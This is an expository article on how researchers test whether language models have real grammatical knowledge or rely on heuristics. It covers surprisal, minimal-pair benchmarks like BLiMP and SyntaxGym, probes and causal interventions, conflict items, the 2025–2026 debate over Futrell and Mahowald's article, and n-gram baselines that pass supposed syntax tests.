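# Heuristics or linguistic knowledge: explaining how language models pass tests of syntax and discourse

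## How grammar and discourse are tested in language models

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next word in a text, or to a word missing from it. Current models learn from very large amounts of text without being given rules of grammar, yet what they write is mostly grammatical. Linguists and computer scientists disagree about why. One explanation is that a model has learned a real generalisation about the language, for example that an English verb agrees in number with its subject. The other is that it relies on a heuristic, a cruder rule such as "match the verb to the closest noun", which gives the right answer in most sentences. Both explanations predict *The dogs bark*, so researchers need sentences for which the predictions differ and a way to score a model on them. Sometimes they also need to examine the network itself.

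Many useful test sentences depend on hierarchical structure, the grouping of words into phrases that sit inside larger phrases. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, gives an example in which a girl who had three dogs *plays*. The noun closest to the verb is the plural *dogs*, but the verb agrees with *girl*, because *who had three dogs* is a clause inside the subject. Matching the verb to its subject therefore gives the correct form, while matching it to the nearest noun does not. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) recounts how Noam Chomsky made such structure central to linguistics. He argued that because people can produce and understand an unlimited number of sentences, they must be applying unconscious rules to hierarchical structures.

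### Next-word prediction and surprisal

Strictly, a model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To score a whole sentence, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The products get tiny very quickly, so researchers usually take logarithms. The surprisal of a word *w* in a context *C* is

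S(w | C) = −log₂ P(w | C)

and its unit is the bit. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10. The less expected the word, the higher the number. Surprisals add where probabilities multiply, so the surprisal of a sentence is the sum over its words.

Here is a small example. The numbers are invented, and no model produced them.

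| Word and context | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| *The* | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| *cats*, after *The* | 1/64 | 6 bits |
| *sleep*, after *The cats* | 1/32 | 5 bits |
| *sleeps*, after *The cats* | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |

*The cats sleep* has a surprisal of 14 bits, which is a probability of 1 in 16,384, while *The cats sleeps* has a surprisal of 19 bits, or 1 in 524,288. The grammatical sentence is 32 times as probable, and the whole difference arises at the verb.

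Psychologists also use surprisal to study human readers. It predicts how much difficulty people have with a word, and *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) gives this as a reason for using it in its tests.

Some models fill in blanks, using the words on both sides, instead of continuing a text. The best known is Google's BERT (2018). To score a sentence with such a model, researchers blank out each token in turn and add up the log probabilities the model gives the original tokens.

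### Minimal pairs and BLiMP

A minimal pair consists of two sentences that differ in one respect, so that one is acceptable and the other is not. The model passes if

P(acceptable sentence) > P(unacceptable sentence).

The minimal-pair test needs no extra training and doesn't require asking the model questions. The pairing matters because a sentence's probability depends on many things besides grammar. A long grammatical sentence full of rare words can be less probable than a short ungrammatical one. The sentences in a good pair have the same length and nearly all the same words, so the grammatical contrast is the most likely source of any difference in probability. Even so, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that probability and grammaticality are distinct.

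*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard collection, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs for English. It covers twelve phenomena in 67 paradigms, each with 1,000 pairs that isolate one contrast. Linguists wrote the templates, and a script filled them from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. Some of the sentences are silly (*Sam ran around some glaciers*), but this does little harm because both sentences in a pair are equally silly. To check the answers, the team had 20 people judge five pairs from every paradigm. The majority vote matched the intended answer on 96.4% of pairs. Individual judgements matched it 88.6% of the time, and this figure serves as the human score.

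The table gives the original study's percentages for five of the twelve phenomena. The 5-gram model predicts each word from only the four words before it. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and the version used here has 774 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Random guessing would score 50%.

| Phenomenon | Acceptable | Unacceptable | 5-gram | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
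| Anaphor agreement | *Many girls insulted themselves.* | *Many girls insulted herself.* | 47.9 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Subject-verb agreement | *These casseroles disgust Kayla.* | *These casseroles disgusts Kayla.* | 60.3 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Filler-gap dependencies | *Brett knew what many waiters find.* | *Brett knew that many waiters find.* | 60.2 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
| Negative polarity items | *The truck has clearly tipped over.* | *The truck has ever tipped over.* | 45.5 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
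| Island effects | *Which bikes is John fixing?* | *Which is John fixing bikes?* | 57.2 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
| All twelve | | | 61.2 | 81.5 | 88.6 |

A filler-gap dependency links a displaced phrase to the empty position where a reader interprets it. In *What did she find?*, for example, *what* is interpreted after *find*. An island is a part of a sentence that no phrase can move out of in this way. Negative polarity items are words like *ever* and *any*, which need a negation or something similar earlier in the sentence.

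Warstadt and colleagues concluded from the 5-gram model's poor overall score that counts of neighbouring words probably cannot solve BLiMP. The same model reached 79.5% on irregular verb forms, though, so crude cues are enough for some of the contrasts. The researchers also warned against treating a high score as proof of human-like knowledge. On the filler-gap paradigms, models more or less succeeded when the bad sentence lacked a gap it needed, and failed when it had a gap it should not have had. A single rule linking *what* to its gap would cover both cases.

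Scoring whole sentences can also mislead. A model might rate *The cats are numerous* above *The cats is numerous* only because *numerous* is more likely after *are* than after *is*, whether or not it expected *are* after *cats*. Researchers can avoid this by comparing only the probabilities of the critical word, here *are* or *is*. When Warstadt and colleagues did this on the paradigms that allow it, the totals hardly changed, although some individual results did.

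### Test suites that compare surprisal at a chosen word

Hu and colleagues based their method on the critical word. They assembled 34 suites of English tests, available on the online platform SyntaxGym. A suite typically has 20 to 30 items, and most items come in four versions. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a later benchmark that reuses the suites, reproduces an item on agreement. The word *is* must be more probable than *are* after *The author near the senators*, and *are* must be more probable than *is* after *The authors near the senator*. A model earns the point only if both inequalities hold. *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models* (2020) explains that a model that generally favours plural verbs therefore gets half of every item right but earns no points. Requiring both inequalities also lowers the chance level to about 25%.

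Other suites borrow more directly from experiments on human readers. In *The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home*, people stumble at *found* because they have taken *kicked* for the main verb and must reread it as "who was kicked". Replacing *kicked* with *forgotten*, which cannot be a main verb in that position, removes the difficulty, and so does writing out *who was kicked*. Hu and colleagues require the surprisal of *found* to fall after either change. They also require the swap from *kicked* to *forgotten* to matter less when *who was* is present, because those words already remove the ambiguity. If a model merely gave *found* a higher surprisal whenever *kicked* came before it, the swap would lower the surprisal about as much with *who was* as without it, and the model would fail the third condition.

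The 34 suites fall into six groups. They test agreement, misleading sentences of this kind, words that need a licenser earlier in the sentence (*ever*, *himself*), the expectation of a main clause after words like *although*, clauses nested in the middle of other clauses, and long-distance dependencies. *Assessing the Syntactic Capabilities of Transformer-based Multilingual Language Models* (2021) presents a Spanish counterpart with 11 adapted suites and 15 new ones. Hu and colleagues designed most of the English suites so that a 5-gram model could not beat chance, and the one they tested never scored appreciably above it. They also found that a model's general accuracy at predicting words was a poor guide to its score on the suites.

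### How well models score on grammar

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) gives the fullest tally of results, reviewing 337 articles on syntax in Transformers, the network design behind virtually all current language models. In the 25 articles that report BLiMP scores, the median model scored above 85% on every kind of agreement but below 75% on binding (which noun *himself* can refer to), argument structure (which verbs take which objects), negative polarity items, quantifiers, islands, and control and raising (which concern verbs that take an infinitive). The review concludes that models do better on formal syntax than on phenomena where syntax meets meaning.

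The average across all models was 72%, lower than GPT-2's score in the original study, presumably because the pool includes many small models and models trained on little text. The strongest model in the pool matched or beat people in seven of the eleven categories the reviewers compared, so the median, which was below 75%, understates what the best models can do. Models that did well on one phenomenon also tended to do well on the others, which the reviewers interpreted as a sign of general syntactic ability.

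Outside BLiMP, the split between form and meaning is less clear. Graichen and colleagues pooled 1,557 accuracy scores from 76 studies in 113 languages. As expected, agreement was easier than average, and negation and argument structure were harder. But tests of hierarchical structure, which is among the most formal parts of syntax, were also harder than average, while binding and coreference were not. Models did better in languages with more digital resources, by roughly seven points for each step on a scale of support.

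### From sentences to discourse

The same comparison works across sentence boundaries, by holding the context fixed and checking which continuation has the lower surprisal. Beyer, Loáiciga and Schlangen (2021) extended SyntaxGym in this way in *Is Incoherence Surprising?*. One of their examples compares a lone ranger who jumps on his horse and then rides into the sunset with one who rides off first and then jumps on the horse. Each sentence is grammatical, and only the order in the second version is wrong. Since continuations differ in length, Beyer and colleagues average the surprisal over the continuation's tokens instead of summing it.

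One study tested the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, on 1,871 five-sentence stories. Shuffling all the sentences raised the surprisal in 86% of cases. When the study shuffled only the sentences before the last and measured the surprisal of the last sentence alone, the score fell to 50%, which is chance. Some of the last sentences turned out to follow well from the shuffled openings. The model chose a story's true ending over an implausible one 61% of the time.

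Controlled tests are harder to design for discourse than for grammar, since a continuation may be probable simply because it describes how the world usually goes. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) addresses this problem for paired-focus constructions such as *let alone*. It measures how strongly a model favours the follow-up sentence that the construction implies, compares this with the model's preference when plain *or* replaces the construction, and counts only the excess as sensitivity to the construction.

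### Probes and causal interventions

All these tests use only the probabilities the model returns, while two other methods look at what happens inside it. One is the probe, a simple classifier that learns to read some property, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, from the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that point in the network, but Graichen and colleagues stress that the model may not use it.

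A causal intervention tests whether a model uses a piece of linguistic information when it makes a prediction. Arora and colleagues run a model on *The author near the senators* and on *The authors near the senators*. They then repeat the first run, but replace part of the activations at one layer with the corresponding part from the second. If the model now predicts *are* instead of *is*, the transferred part carries the subject's number and the prediction depends on it. They measure the effect as the change in the odds between the two verbs. Only 19% of the studies in the 2026 review use interventions.

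### Why the evidence comes mostly from small, open models

The strongest commercial models are closed, meaning that users send in text and get text back. According to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026), no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 has returned probabilities for words the user chooses. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) notes that some services return probabilities for the few most likely words, but an ungrammatical word will seldom be among them. Researchers need these probabilities to calculate surprisal. Closed models also don't provide the activations needed for probes and interventions. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, provide both probabilities and activations.

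Researchers can test a closed model by asking it directly. *CxMP* (2026), a minimal-pair benchmark for constructions and their meanings, tests GPT-5 this way. The prompt lists two options, labelled A and B, in random order and tells the model to choose the more likely one. This differs from the measurement on open models because, as Michaelov and colleagues argue, what a model writes about its probabilities is not guaranteed to match the probabilities themselves. Providers also update their models and add hidden instructions, so a result may not hold a few months later for a model with the same name.

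Knowing what text a model was trained on helps researchers tell whether it has generalised or memorised a sentence. Partly for this reason, Hu and colleagues trained their own models on 1 to 42 million tokens. Arora and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models all trained on the same text in the same order. Training many models from scratch is affordable only at small sizes.

Even recent studies mostly test models of modest size. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) covers seven models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, and *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (November 2026) covers models of up to 9 billion. *BLiMPPI* (2026), a benchmark for polarity items in many languages, is unusual in including models of up to 70 billion, although Chang and Bergen were already describing models of up to 500 billion in 2023.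 Small and old models are even more common in the 2026 review, where BERT and its variants supply 58% of the results.

The gap probably makes models look worse at grammar than the best of them are. Across the 77 models in *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a minimal-pair benchmark for Quebec French, accuracy rises strongly with size. The number of parameters may not be the only cause, since Warstadt and colleagues found that four sizes of GPT-2 with the same training text all scored about 84% on BLiMP, and credited most of the differences between models to the amount of text. A failure by GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence about a system with far more parameters and training text. It is less clear how the gap affects explanations of success, because a larger model that gives the same right answers may have learned a better rule or memorised more.

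## What counts as a heuristic and what counts as linguistic knowledge

A heuristic is a rule that relies on cues other than the relevant linguistic structure, so it is right only where the cues and the structure lead to the same answer. A linguistic generalisation is a rule about grammatical categories and how words group into phrases, and it covers words and sentences the learner has never seen. Making the verb agree with the closest noun also works on new words, but it is a heuristic because it ignores how words group into phrases.

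Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, point out that frequency, length and plausibility affect people's reading times and grammaticality judgements as well as a model's probabilities. A model's use of such cues is therefore a problem only when they decide a question that the structure should decide.

### Heuristics by the cue they use

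Most of the heuristics that researchers worry about use one of six cues. The examples here are invented.

| Cue | Rule | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | Choose the commoner verb form, *is* | *The key is here.* | *The keys are here.* |
| Local word sequence | Choose the word that most often follows the last two words | *The keys are here.* | *The keys, as usual, are here.* |
| Recency | Agree with the closest noun before the verb | *The keys are here.* | *The keys to the cabinet are here.* |
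| Position | Agree with the first noun | *The keys to the cabinet are here.* | *The cabinet's keys are here.* |
| Word overlap | If one sentence contains the words of another, infer the other | *The nurse and the doctor left*, so *the doctor left* | *The nurse near the doctor left*, so *the doctor left* |
| Plausibility | Choose the reading that fits how the world usually goes | *The dog bit the man*: the dog did the biting | *The man bit the dog*: the dog did the biting |

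The word-overlap rule is the target of HANS, a 2019 dataset of sentence pairs on which the rule gives wrong inferences.

The last column lists conflict items, sentences on which the heuristic and the linguistic generalisation predict different answers. A conflict item for one heuristic may not be one for another. A system that matches the verb to the closest noun fails on *The keys to the cabinet are here*, but a system that matches it to the first noun passes. The reverse is true of *The cabinet's keys are here*, so a test of agreement needs both kinds of sentence.

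A system that always made the verb agree with the first noun would score 100% on the subject-verb agreement sentences in the benchmark BLiMP, according to Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*. In two thirds of these sentences the subject is right next to the verb. In the rest another noun comes between them, as in *A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes*, but the subject is still the first noun.

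### Four criteria for linguistic knowledge

Getting conflict items right is the most obvious criterion for linguistic knowledge. Researchers also look for rules that don't depend on particular words, that several constructions share, and that the model actually uses to compute its answer.

Researchers were asking whether children's grammar depends on particular words long before language models existed. Two-year-olds use *the* and *a* almost without error, but the psychologist Michael Tomasello argued that they might be repeating memorised chunks. One way to check is to take the nouns a child uses with either article and calculate the percentage used with both. This percentage, called overlap, is usually only 20 to 40%, which looks like memorisation.

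A low overlap is also what a real rule predicts in a small sample, as Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026), in *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models*, explain. Suppose that articles and nouns combine freely, and that a noun takes its favourite article with probability *p*. The chance that both articles turn up in *k* uses of the noun is

1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ

Nouns tend to occur more often with one article than the other (people talk about *the bathroom* but *a bath*), and across a billion words of American English the more common article appears about 82% of the time. At that rate, the chance that a child uses a noun with both articles is zero if the noun is used once, about 30% if it is used twice, and about 63% if it is used five times. Most nouns in a recording are rare, so overlap, the share of nouns used with both articles, has to be low. The full calculation, which allows for this,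 predicts an average overlap of 0.242 for the 12 English children in the study, and the actual average was 0.251.

Vázquez Martínez and Yang then had 45 language models choose the article everywhere one of these children had used one. Thirty models passed the overlap test, including some trained on only 10 million words, about as many as the children had heard. Those small models had learned that either article can go with any noun, but they failed a test of when to use each one. A child may keep the mother's article, answering *I'll make you a gate* with *Found a gate*, or switch it, answering *Have you ever had an itch?* with *That's the itch over there*. The children switched 22.6% of the time and adults talking to each other switched 21.5% of the time, while two of the small models switched about 43% of the time.

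Only two of the 45 models passed both tests, and they had trained on 100 million and 30 billion words. But among the bigger models, the difference between passing and failing could be small. To pass, a model only had to show no statistically significant difference from the benchmark across 12 children, and a model with a switching rate of 23.9% passed while one with 24.7% failed. The study also excluded models with a billion or more parameters.

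A rule that several constructions share is better evidence of grammar than a separate heuristic for each. The models that detected a missing gap on BLiMP but not a superfluous one did not meet this criterion. However, speakers' rules also have exceptions. Most English verbs that take an object have a passive, but *resemble* does not, so a criterion that required perfect sharing would exclude English speakers too.

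Millière takes three conditions from philosophical theories of representation to judge whether a model uses linguistic information internally. A pattern of activation represents the subject's number, for example, if it carries information about that number, if the model uses the information to choose the verb, and if the pattern can be wrong. In practice, the last condition means that if a model produces *The keys to the cabinet is* because its internal record of the subject's number is wrong, correcting the record should correct the verb.

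### Hard cases for the criteria

A system that always made the verb agree with the first noun would handle invented nouns, since its rule applies to any noun. The rule even works across constructions. Kodner and colleagues found that it solves a BLiMP set on reflexive pronouns such as *herself*, and GPT-2 scores 100% on that set. If a researcher changed the number of the first noun inside the system, the verb would change too, just as it would if the system tracked subjects. Only sentences like *The cabinet's keys are here*, where the first noun is not the subject, would show the difference. The other three criteria therefore mean little unless researchers also apply them to conflict items.

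Suppose someone repairs a heuristic each time it fails. "Agree with the closest noun" becomes "agree with the closest noun that doesn't belong to a preposition", which gets both cabinet sentences right. This fails on *The keys the guard lost are here*, so it needs another exception for nouns inside relative clauses. After enough repairs, the rule may be right for every sentence anyone will ever say. If the repairs together pick out the noun that heads the subject phrase, whatever the phrase contains, the rule has become the grammatical one. If they are a long list of word patterns, it is still a heuristic, because the list doesn't cover every grammatical sentence.

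Ordinary text can't distinguish these two possibilities. Very complicated test sentences might, but people also lose track of *The keys the guard the thief bribed lost are here*, and linguists attribute that to limited memory, not ignorance of grammar. Evidence from inside the model matters most in this case, though it hardly matters to someone who only wants correct sentences.

Human errors make the distinction harder to draw. On one set of agreement sentences that Futrell and Mahowald discuss, human accuracy was 85%. GPT-2 preferred the right verb in 79% of the sentences with singular subjects and in all of those with plural subjects. Speakers often make the verb agree with a nearby noun instead of the subject, but nobody concludes from this that they have not learned agreement.

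They also read in a shallow way that psycholinguists call "good enough". Kiel Christianson, Fernanda Ferreira and colleagues reported in 2001 that after reading sentences like *While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed*, many people answered that Anna had dressed the baby. Grammatically, *the baby* is the subject of *spit up*, so Anna was dressing herself. The readers had formed a plausible interpretation early and never fully revised it.

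A speaker can have the generalisation and still use the shortcut, so perfect accuracy on conflict items is too strict a criterion. A fairer one is whether a model does as well as people do on the same sentences and much better than it would by using the heuristic alone. Millière warns against a double standard in which researchers excuse human errors as slips but count every model error as proof of incompetence. Human errors do differ in that they often go away when researchers remove the distraction or time pressure. But models may have something comparable to distraction. Millière suggests that several mechanisms inside a network may compete to determine its output, so that a model sometimes gets a sentence wrong although it contains a mechanism that would have got it right.

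### From passing a test to having the grammar

The usual argument from a good score has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model gives each grammatical sentence in the test a higher probability than its ungrammatical partner.
2. The difference in probability reflects grammaticality and not some other property of the sentences.
3. A system can do this only if it has the grammatical generalisation that the test is about.
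4. Therefore the model has that generalisation.

Premise 2 would fail without minimal pairs. In an example from Futrell and Mahowald, GPT-2 assigns the ungrammatical *Snails died the old* a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical *The ancient crustaceans expired* about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times as probable because its words are more common. The premise is reasonable when the pairs are good.

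Kodner and colleagues object mainly to premise 3. If anything other than the grammar could produce the score, the score shows only how well the model predicts. The first-noun rule is one such alternative. They add that neural networks are notorious for finding unintended regularities. For example, they found that checking whether the verb after the pronoun ends in *-ing* is almost enough to choose the right sentence in one set of BLiMP pairs on reflexives. They conclude that researchers should assume models take such shortcuts until someone shows otherwise.

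That last step goes further than the objection. As Kodner and colleagues acknowledge, the existence of a shortcut doesn't show that any model uses it. GPT-2 may have scored 100% on the reflexives by the first-noun rule, by the right rule or by something else, and the test set doesn't distinguish between these. A researcher can repair premise 3 by adding conflict items for each rival. No test excludes every possible rival, but it only needs to exclude the serious ones. "Agree with the first noun" is a serious candidate because it is simple and works for most English sentences, so a network could easily pick it up, whereas a rule that works only for sentences about senators is not. Once a model gets the right answer wherever the simple rivals fail, the grammatical generalisation is the best remaining explanation, though not a certain one.

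Even then, a model may not process language as people do. Kodner and colleagues borrow a comparison with two clocks that look alike from the outside, one digital and one analogue. Knowing how one works doesn't tell us how the other does. We can still conclude that the model has a grammatical generalisation, but not that the human mind has the same one in the same form.

### From failing a test to not having the grammar

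Failing a test does not show that a model lacks the generalisation being tested. That conclusion would follow if anyone who had the generalisation passed the test, but even people who have it do not always pass.

One reason is that the answer key may be wrong about the language. Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, object to tests built on strict rules, meaning generalisations with variables that any member of a category can fill, regardless of frequency, similarity or context. They argue that human judgements are a matter of degree and depend on all three. In their view, speakers know a large network of constructions, which are learned pairings of form and function whose open slots accept some fillers and not others. *X is the new Y* gives *50 is the new 40* and *Semiconductor chips are the new oil*, but *Orange is the new oil* is baffling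 without a special context. Meanings don't follow strict rules either. A rule that green things are always green gets green tea wrong, because green tea is more yellow than green.

They also have an example of a failure that went away. A 2023 study compared models with fixed labels, acceptable or unacceptable, and found poor agreement. Other researchers compared graded scores from models with the human judgements themselves and found a strong positive correlation. The apparent ignorance of grammar was partly due to a crude measure.

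This defence of models doesn't cover every failure. Weissweiler and colleagues allow that some constructions may be fully abstract, and where speakers are unanimous, their theory and a theory of strict rules predict the same answers. Ármannsson, Nowenstein and Sigurðsson describe such a case in Icelandic, in a commentary published alongside Futrell and Mahowald's article. In a sentence like *She is a good teacher*, the Icelandic word for *good* takes the gender of *teacher*, whatever the gender of the subject. Native speakers accepted 99% of the correct sentences and 0.3% of the incorrect ones. The models tested were state of the art in 2024, but the best reached 57% accuracy, and nearly all the others scored below chance.

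A score below chance is more informative than one at chance, because random guessing doesn't produce it. The models often preferred an adjective that matched the subject, so they seem to have been following a wrong rule. This pattern of errors is much better evidence of a heuristic than a low score alone. The models had also trained on far more Icelandic than any child hears.

Researchers disagree about whether we learn more from a model's failures or its successes. Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman argued in 2022 that we learn more from successes, because one success proves that some neural network can learn the pattern, while a failure may only reflect the present state of the technology. Kodner and colleagues hold the opposite view, because a success may come from a shortcut, while a failure proves that this particular model, trained in this way, is not a good model of human cognition. The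 two sides are largely answering different questions. One well-controlled success is enough to show that a network can learn agreement from text, but a single systematic difference counts for more than a high average score when the question is whether GPT-2 handles English as people do.

### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

Futrell and Mahowald's article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* drew 25 critical commentaries. Their reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), gives the plainest statement of the defence, that today's models "do not rely purely on shallow heuristics". They concede that earlier models often did. In a 2018 study, networks trained to turn statements into questions learned a rule based on word order. In more recent work, networks trained on the same data with a more realistic objective learned the hierarchical rule. Futrell and Mahowald also cite evidence from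 controlled behavioural tests, probes and causal interventions.

The word "purely" matters because Futrell and Mahowald accept that a model's analysis of a sentence can be wrong and that its generalisations don't always match people's. They give strong evidence that models contain some hierarchical structure, but it leaves open how much of a model's success on any one construction comes from that structure and how much from simpler cues, so each construction needs its own evidence.

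The commentary furthest from Futrell and Mahowald's view is Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), *Large language models are not about natural language*. It calls the models "useless for linguistics", arguing that they are probabilistic systems that analyse strings of words, while the human mind builds hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald call this line of reasoning the String Statistics Strawman. As they reconstruct it, language is a system of structures, models are statistical and learn from strings, and Chomsky argued in 1957 that string statistics cannot capture grammar, so models do not model language.

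The argument doesn't show that a model that learns from strings represents only strings. Children learn from sound, and nobody infers that they know only patterns of sound. A probabilistic model can also represent hierarchy. For example, a probabilistic context-free grammar, a standard tool in computational linguistics, builds sentences from nested phrases and gives each sentence a probability. Futrell and Mahowald are clearly right that it takes experiments to find out whether a given network does anything similar.

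Bolhuis and colleagues also argue, on empirical grounds, that people cannot acquire languages whose rules count words instead of using phrases, whereas language models learn such "impossible languages" just as well as real ones. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, reach a similar conclusion from a review of the literature. Futrell and Mahowald answer that in the best-known study, which they co-authored, every impossible variant was harder for models to learn than English. They add that people in a 2003 brain-imaging experiment learned an impossible version of Italian about as accurately as the real one.

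Even if the critics are right about learning, a model trained on English may not use word-counting rules for English, since a system that can learn both kinds of rule might have learned either. The dispute over impossible languages is about whether models are good stand-ins for children, and it provides little evidence about which rule a trained model applies.

Other critics test models with explicit questions. Murphy and colleagues asked one model to draw a syntactic tree, and asked others whether *Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts* is grammatical if *glart* can mean both a kind of alien and "to please". Futrell and Mahowald say that they, as professional linguists, were unsure how to answer. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6, it gave the intended answer and added a sensible caveat about which noun was being pleased.

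Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, is blunter about such tests. He notes that his five-year-old is a highly competent speaker who can't draw a parse tree or explain what makes a sentence ungrammatical, and writes, "What counts is use!" He also reports that base models, which have only learned to predict text, seem unable to give explicit grammaticality judgements, even though their surprisal distinguishes grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. This is a good reason not to infer that a model lacks grammatical knowledge because it answers a question about grammar badly.

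Use is an imperfect criterion for having grammar, though, because heuristics give the right answer in most ordinary sentences, so fluent text alone doesn't reveal which rule produced it. Still, long conversations on any subject are a far wider test than a thousand sentences from one template, and a system with only a few crude rules would soon make revealing errors. Lupyan doesn't rely on fluency alone, since he thinks that using language requires some representation of hierarchical structure and that the evidence suggests models have one.

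*Language Models Model Language* (2025) comes close to giving up the distinction between heuristics and linguistic knowledge. Following the linguist Witold Mańczak, it treats language as the totality of texts and frequency as its organising principle, and it dismisses demands for "deep structure" as standards from the critics' own theories. On that view, a model that tracks frequencies well enough knows everything there is to know about a language. But the first-noun rule and the subject rule still give different verbs in a sentence that no text contains, and a theory without deep structure must explain why speakers agree on which verb is right.

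Other commentators accept much of what models can do and ask what it explains. *Are Language Models Models?* (Resnik, 2026) applies the vision scientist David Marr's levels of analysis, which separate the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. Resnik finds the case for language models as models of the mind weak at all three levels and would rather call them tools. *Across the Levels of Analysis* (Nair and Phillips, 2026) uses the same framework to argue that probabilities estimated by machines are not enough to explain how people predict words. Futrell and Mahowald point out that neither commentary dismisses models as bundles of string heuristics. A model could therefore have real grammatical knowledge and still be a poor guide to how people read a sentence.

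Futrell and Mahowald reject the demand that internal evidence include a circuit that implements a grammatical function perfectly, because no one would find such a circuit in a brain either. They also warn against being too lenient, because an interpretability method that is too flexible can find grammatical structure in a network that doesn't have it.

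## Tests that can be passed without grammar

A high score on a grammar test is evidence of grammatical knowledge only if a system without that knowledge would score lower. Researchers check this by running the same sentences through a baseline, a system known to lack that knowledge. The baseline is usually an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the few words before it and cannot group words into phrases. If the n-gram model passes, a neural network's pass is no evidence that the network has learned the structure being tested.

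### Choosing between questions by pairs of words

English yes/no questions are an early example. To turn *The little boy who is crying is hurt* into a question, speakers move the second *is*, which belongs to the main clause, to the front: *Is the little boy who is crying hurt?* Moving the first *is* gives the ungrammatical *Is the little boy who crying is hurt?* Linguists who follow Chomsky have often cited such questions as evidence for inborn knowledge of grammar, arguing that children get them right before hearing any examples.

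In 2005, Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen challenged this argument with a bigram model, which predicts each word from the word before it. They trained it on 10,705 utterances by adults to children under two. None of the utterances was a question of this type, yet the model chose the grammatical version in 96 of 100 pairs.

Kam, Stoyneshka and colleagues (2008), in *Bigrams and the Richness of the Stimulus*, rebuilt the model, got 87 pairs right, and worked out how it made its choices. The two questions about the boy contain the same pairs of neighbouring words, except for three pairs in each. The model estimates the probability of a word *b* after a word *a* as

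P(b | a) = ½ × C(a b) / C(a) + ½ × C(b) / N

where C counts occurrences in the training text and N is the number of words in it. If the pair never occurs there, the first half is zero and only the general frequency of *b* matters. The three pairs that differ come out as follows.

| Question | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | *who is*: 0.1348 | *is crying*: 0.00004 | *crying hurt*: 0.00003 |
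| Ungrammatical | *who crying*: 0.00004 | *crying is*: 0.0072 | *is hurt*: 0.00003 |

The two estimates for *crying* are equal, as are the two for *hurt*, so they cancel. The difference between the remaining estimates, for *who is* and *crying is*, makes the grammatical question about 19 times as probable.

All the test questions came from one template, so every grammatical version contained *who is* or *that is*. These two word pairs explain 80 of the 87 correct choices. In the training text, all 12 cases of *who is* came from questions like *Who is in there?* and all 23 cases of *that is* came from sentences like *That is a rose*, not from relative clauses. The model succeeded because English happens to use the same words in relative clauses.

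When Kam and colleagues relabelled the relative pronouns so that they no longer matched the question word *who* or the pointing word *that*, the model chose correctly in only 18% of pairs and could not choose in another 46%, because the two versions were equally probable. It also did badly on questions that lack the helpful word pair, getting 49% right on questions like *Does the boy who plays the drum want a cookie?* and 32.5% on comparable questions in Dutch. On questions like *Is the wagon your sister is pushing red?* it was right 35% of the time, wrong 15% and undecided otherwise, so these questions may still contain a weak cue.

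Kam and colleagues tested only the simplest kind of statistical learning, so they did not conclude that statistical learning fails in general. They asked anyone who reports such learning to identify the evidence in the training text that produced it.

### A priming experiment without the syntax

A much cleverer experiment can also mislead researchers. People who have just read a sentence with a certain structure find the next sentence with that structure less surprising, an effect called priming. In 2019 Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen looked for it in 75 LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads a text one word at a time. They gave each network a little extra training on 20 sentences of one type, then measured how much surprisal fell on 50 new sentences of the same type and of other types. They used seven types, five of them with relative clauses. Surprisal fell more when the types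 matched, and Prasad and colleagues concluded that the networks keep track of abstract syntactic properties.

In *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, Kodner and Gupta (2020) repeated the experiment with n-gram models that used sequences of up to four words. The matching type had the larger effect in six of the seven cases. Short sequences can help here because *that the* occurs in *the cake that the baker baked* but not in *the baker that baked the cake*.

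For a second baseline, Kodner and Gupta gave the original LSTMs extra training on sentences with scrambled word order, leaving the test sentences intact. Again, training on the matching sentence type had the larger effect in six of seven cases. The scrambled sentences had no syntax, but they still contained words typical of their type. Prasad and colleagues had limited how many words the two sets shared, but they had also required every sentence to make sense, which restricts the words that can fill a template.

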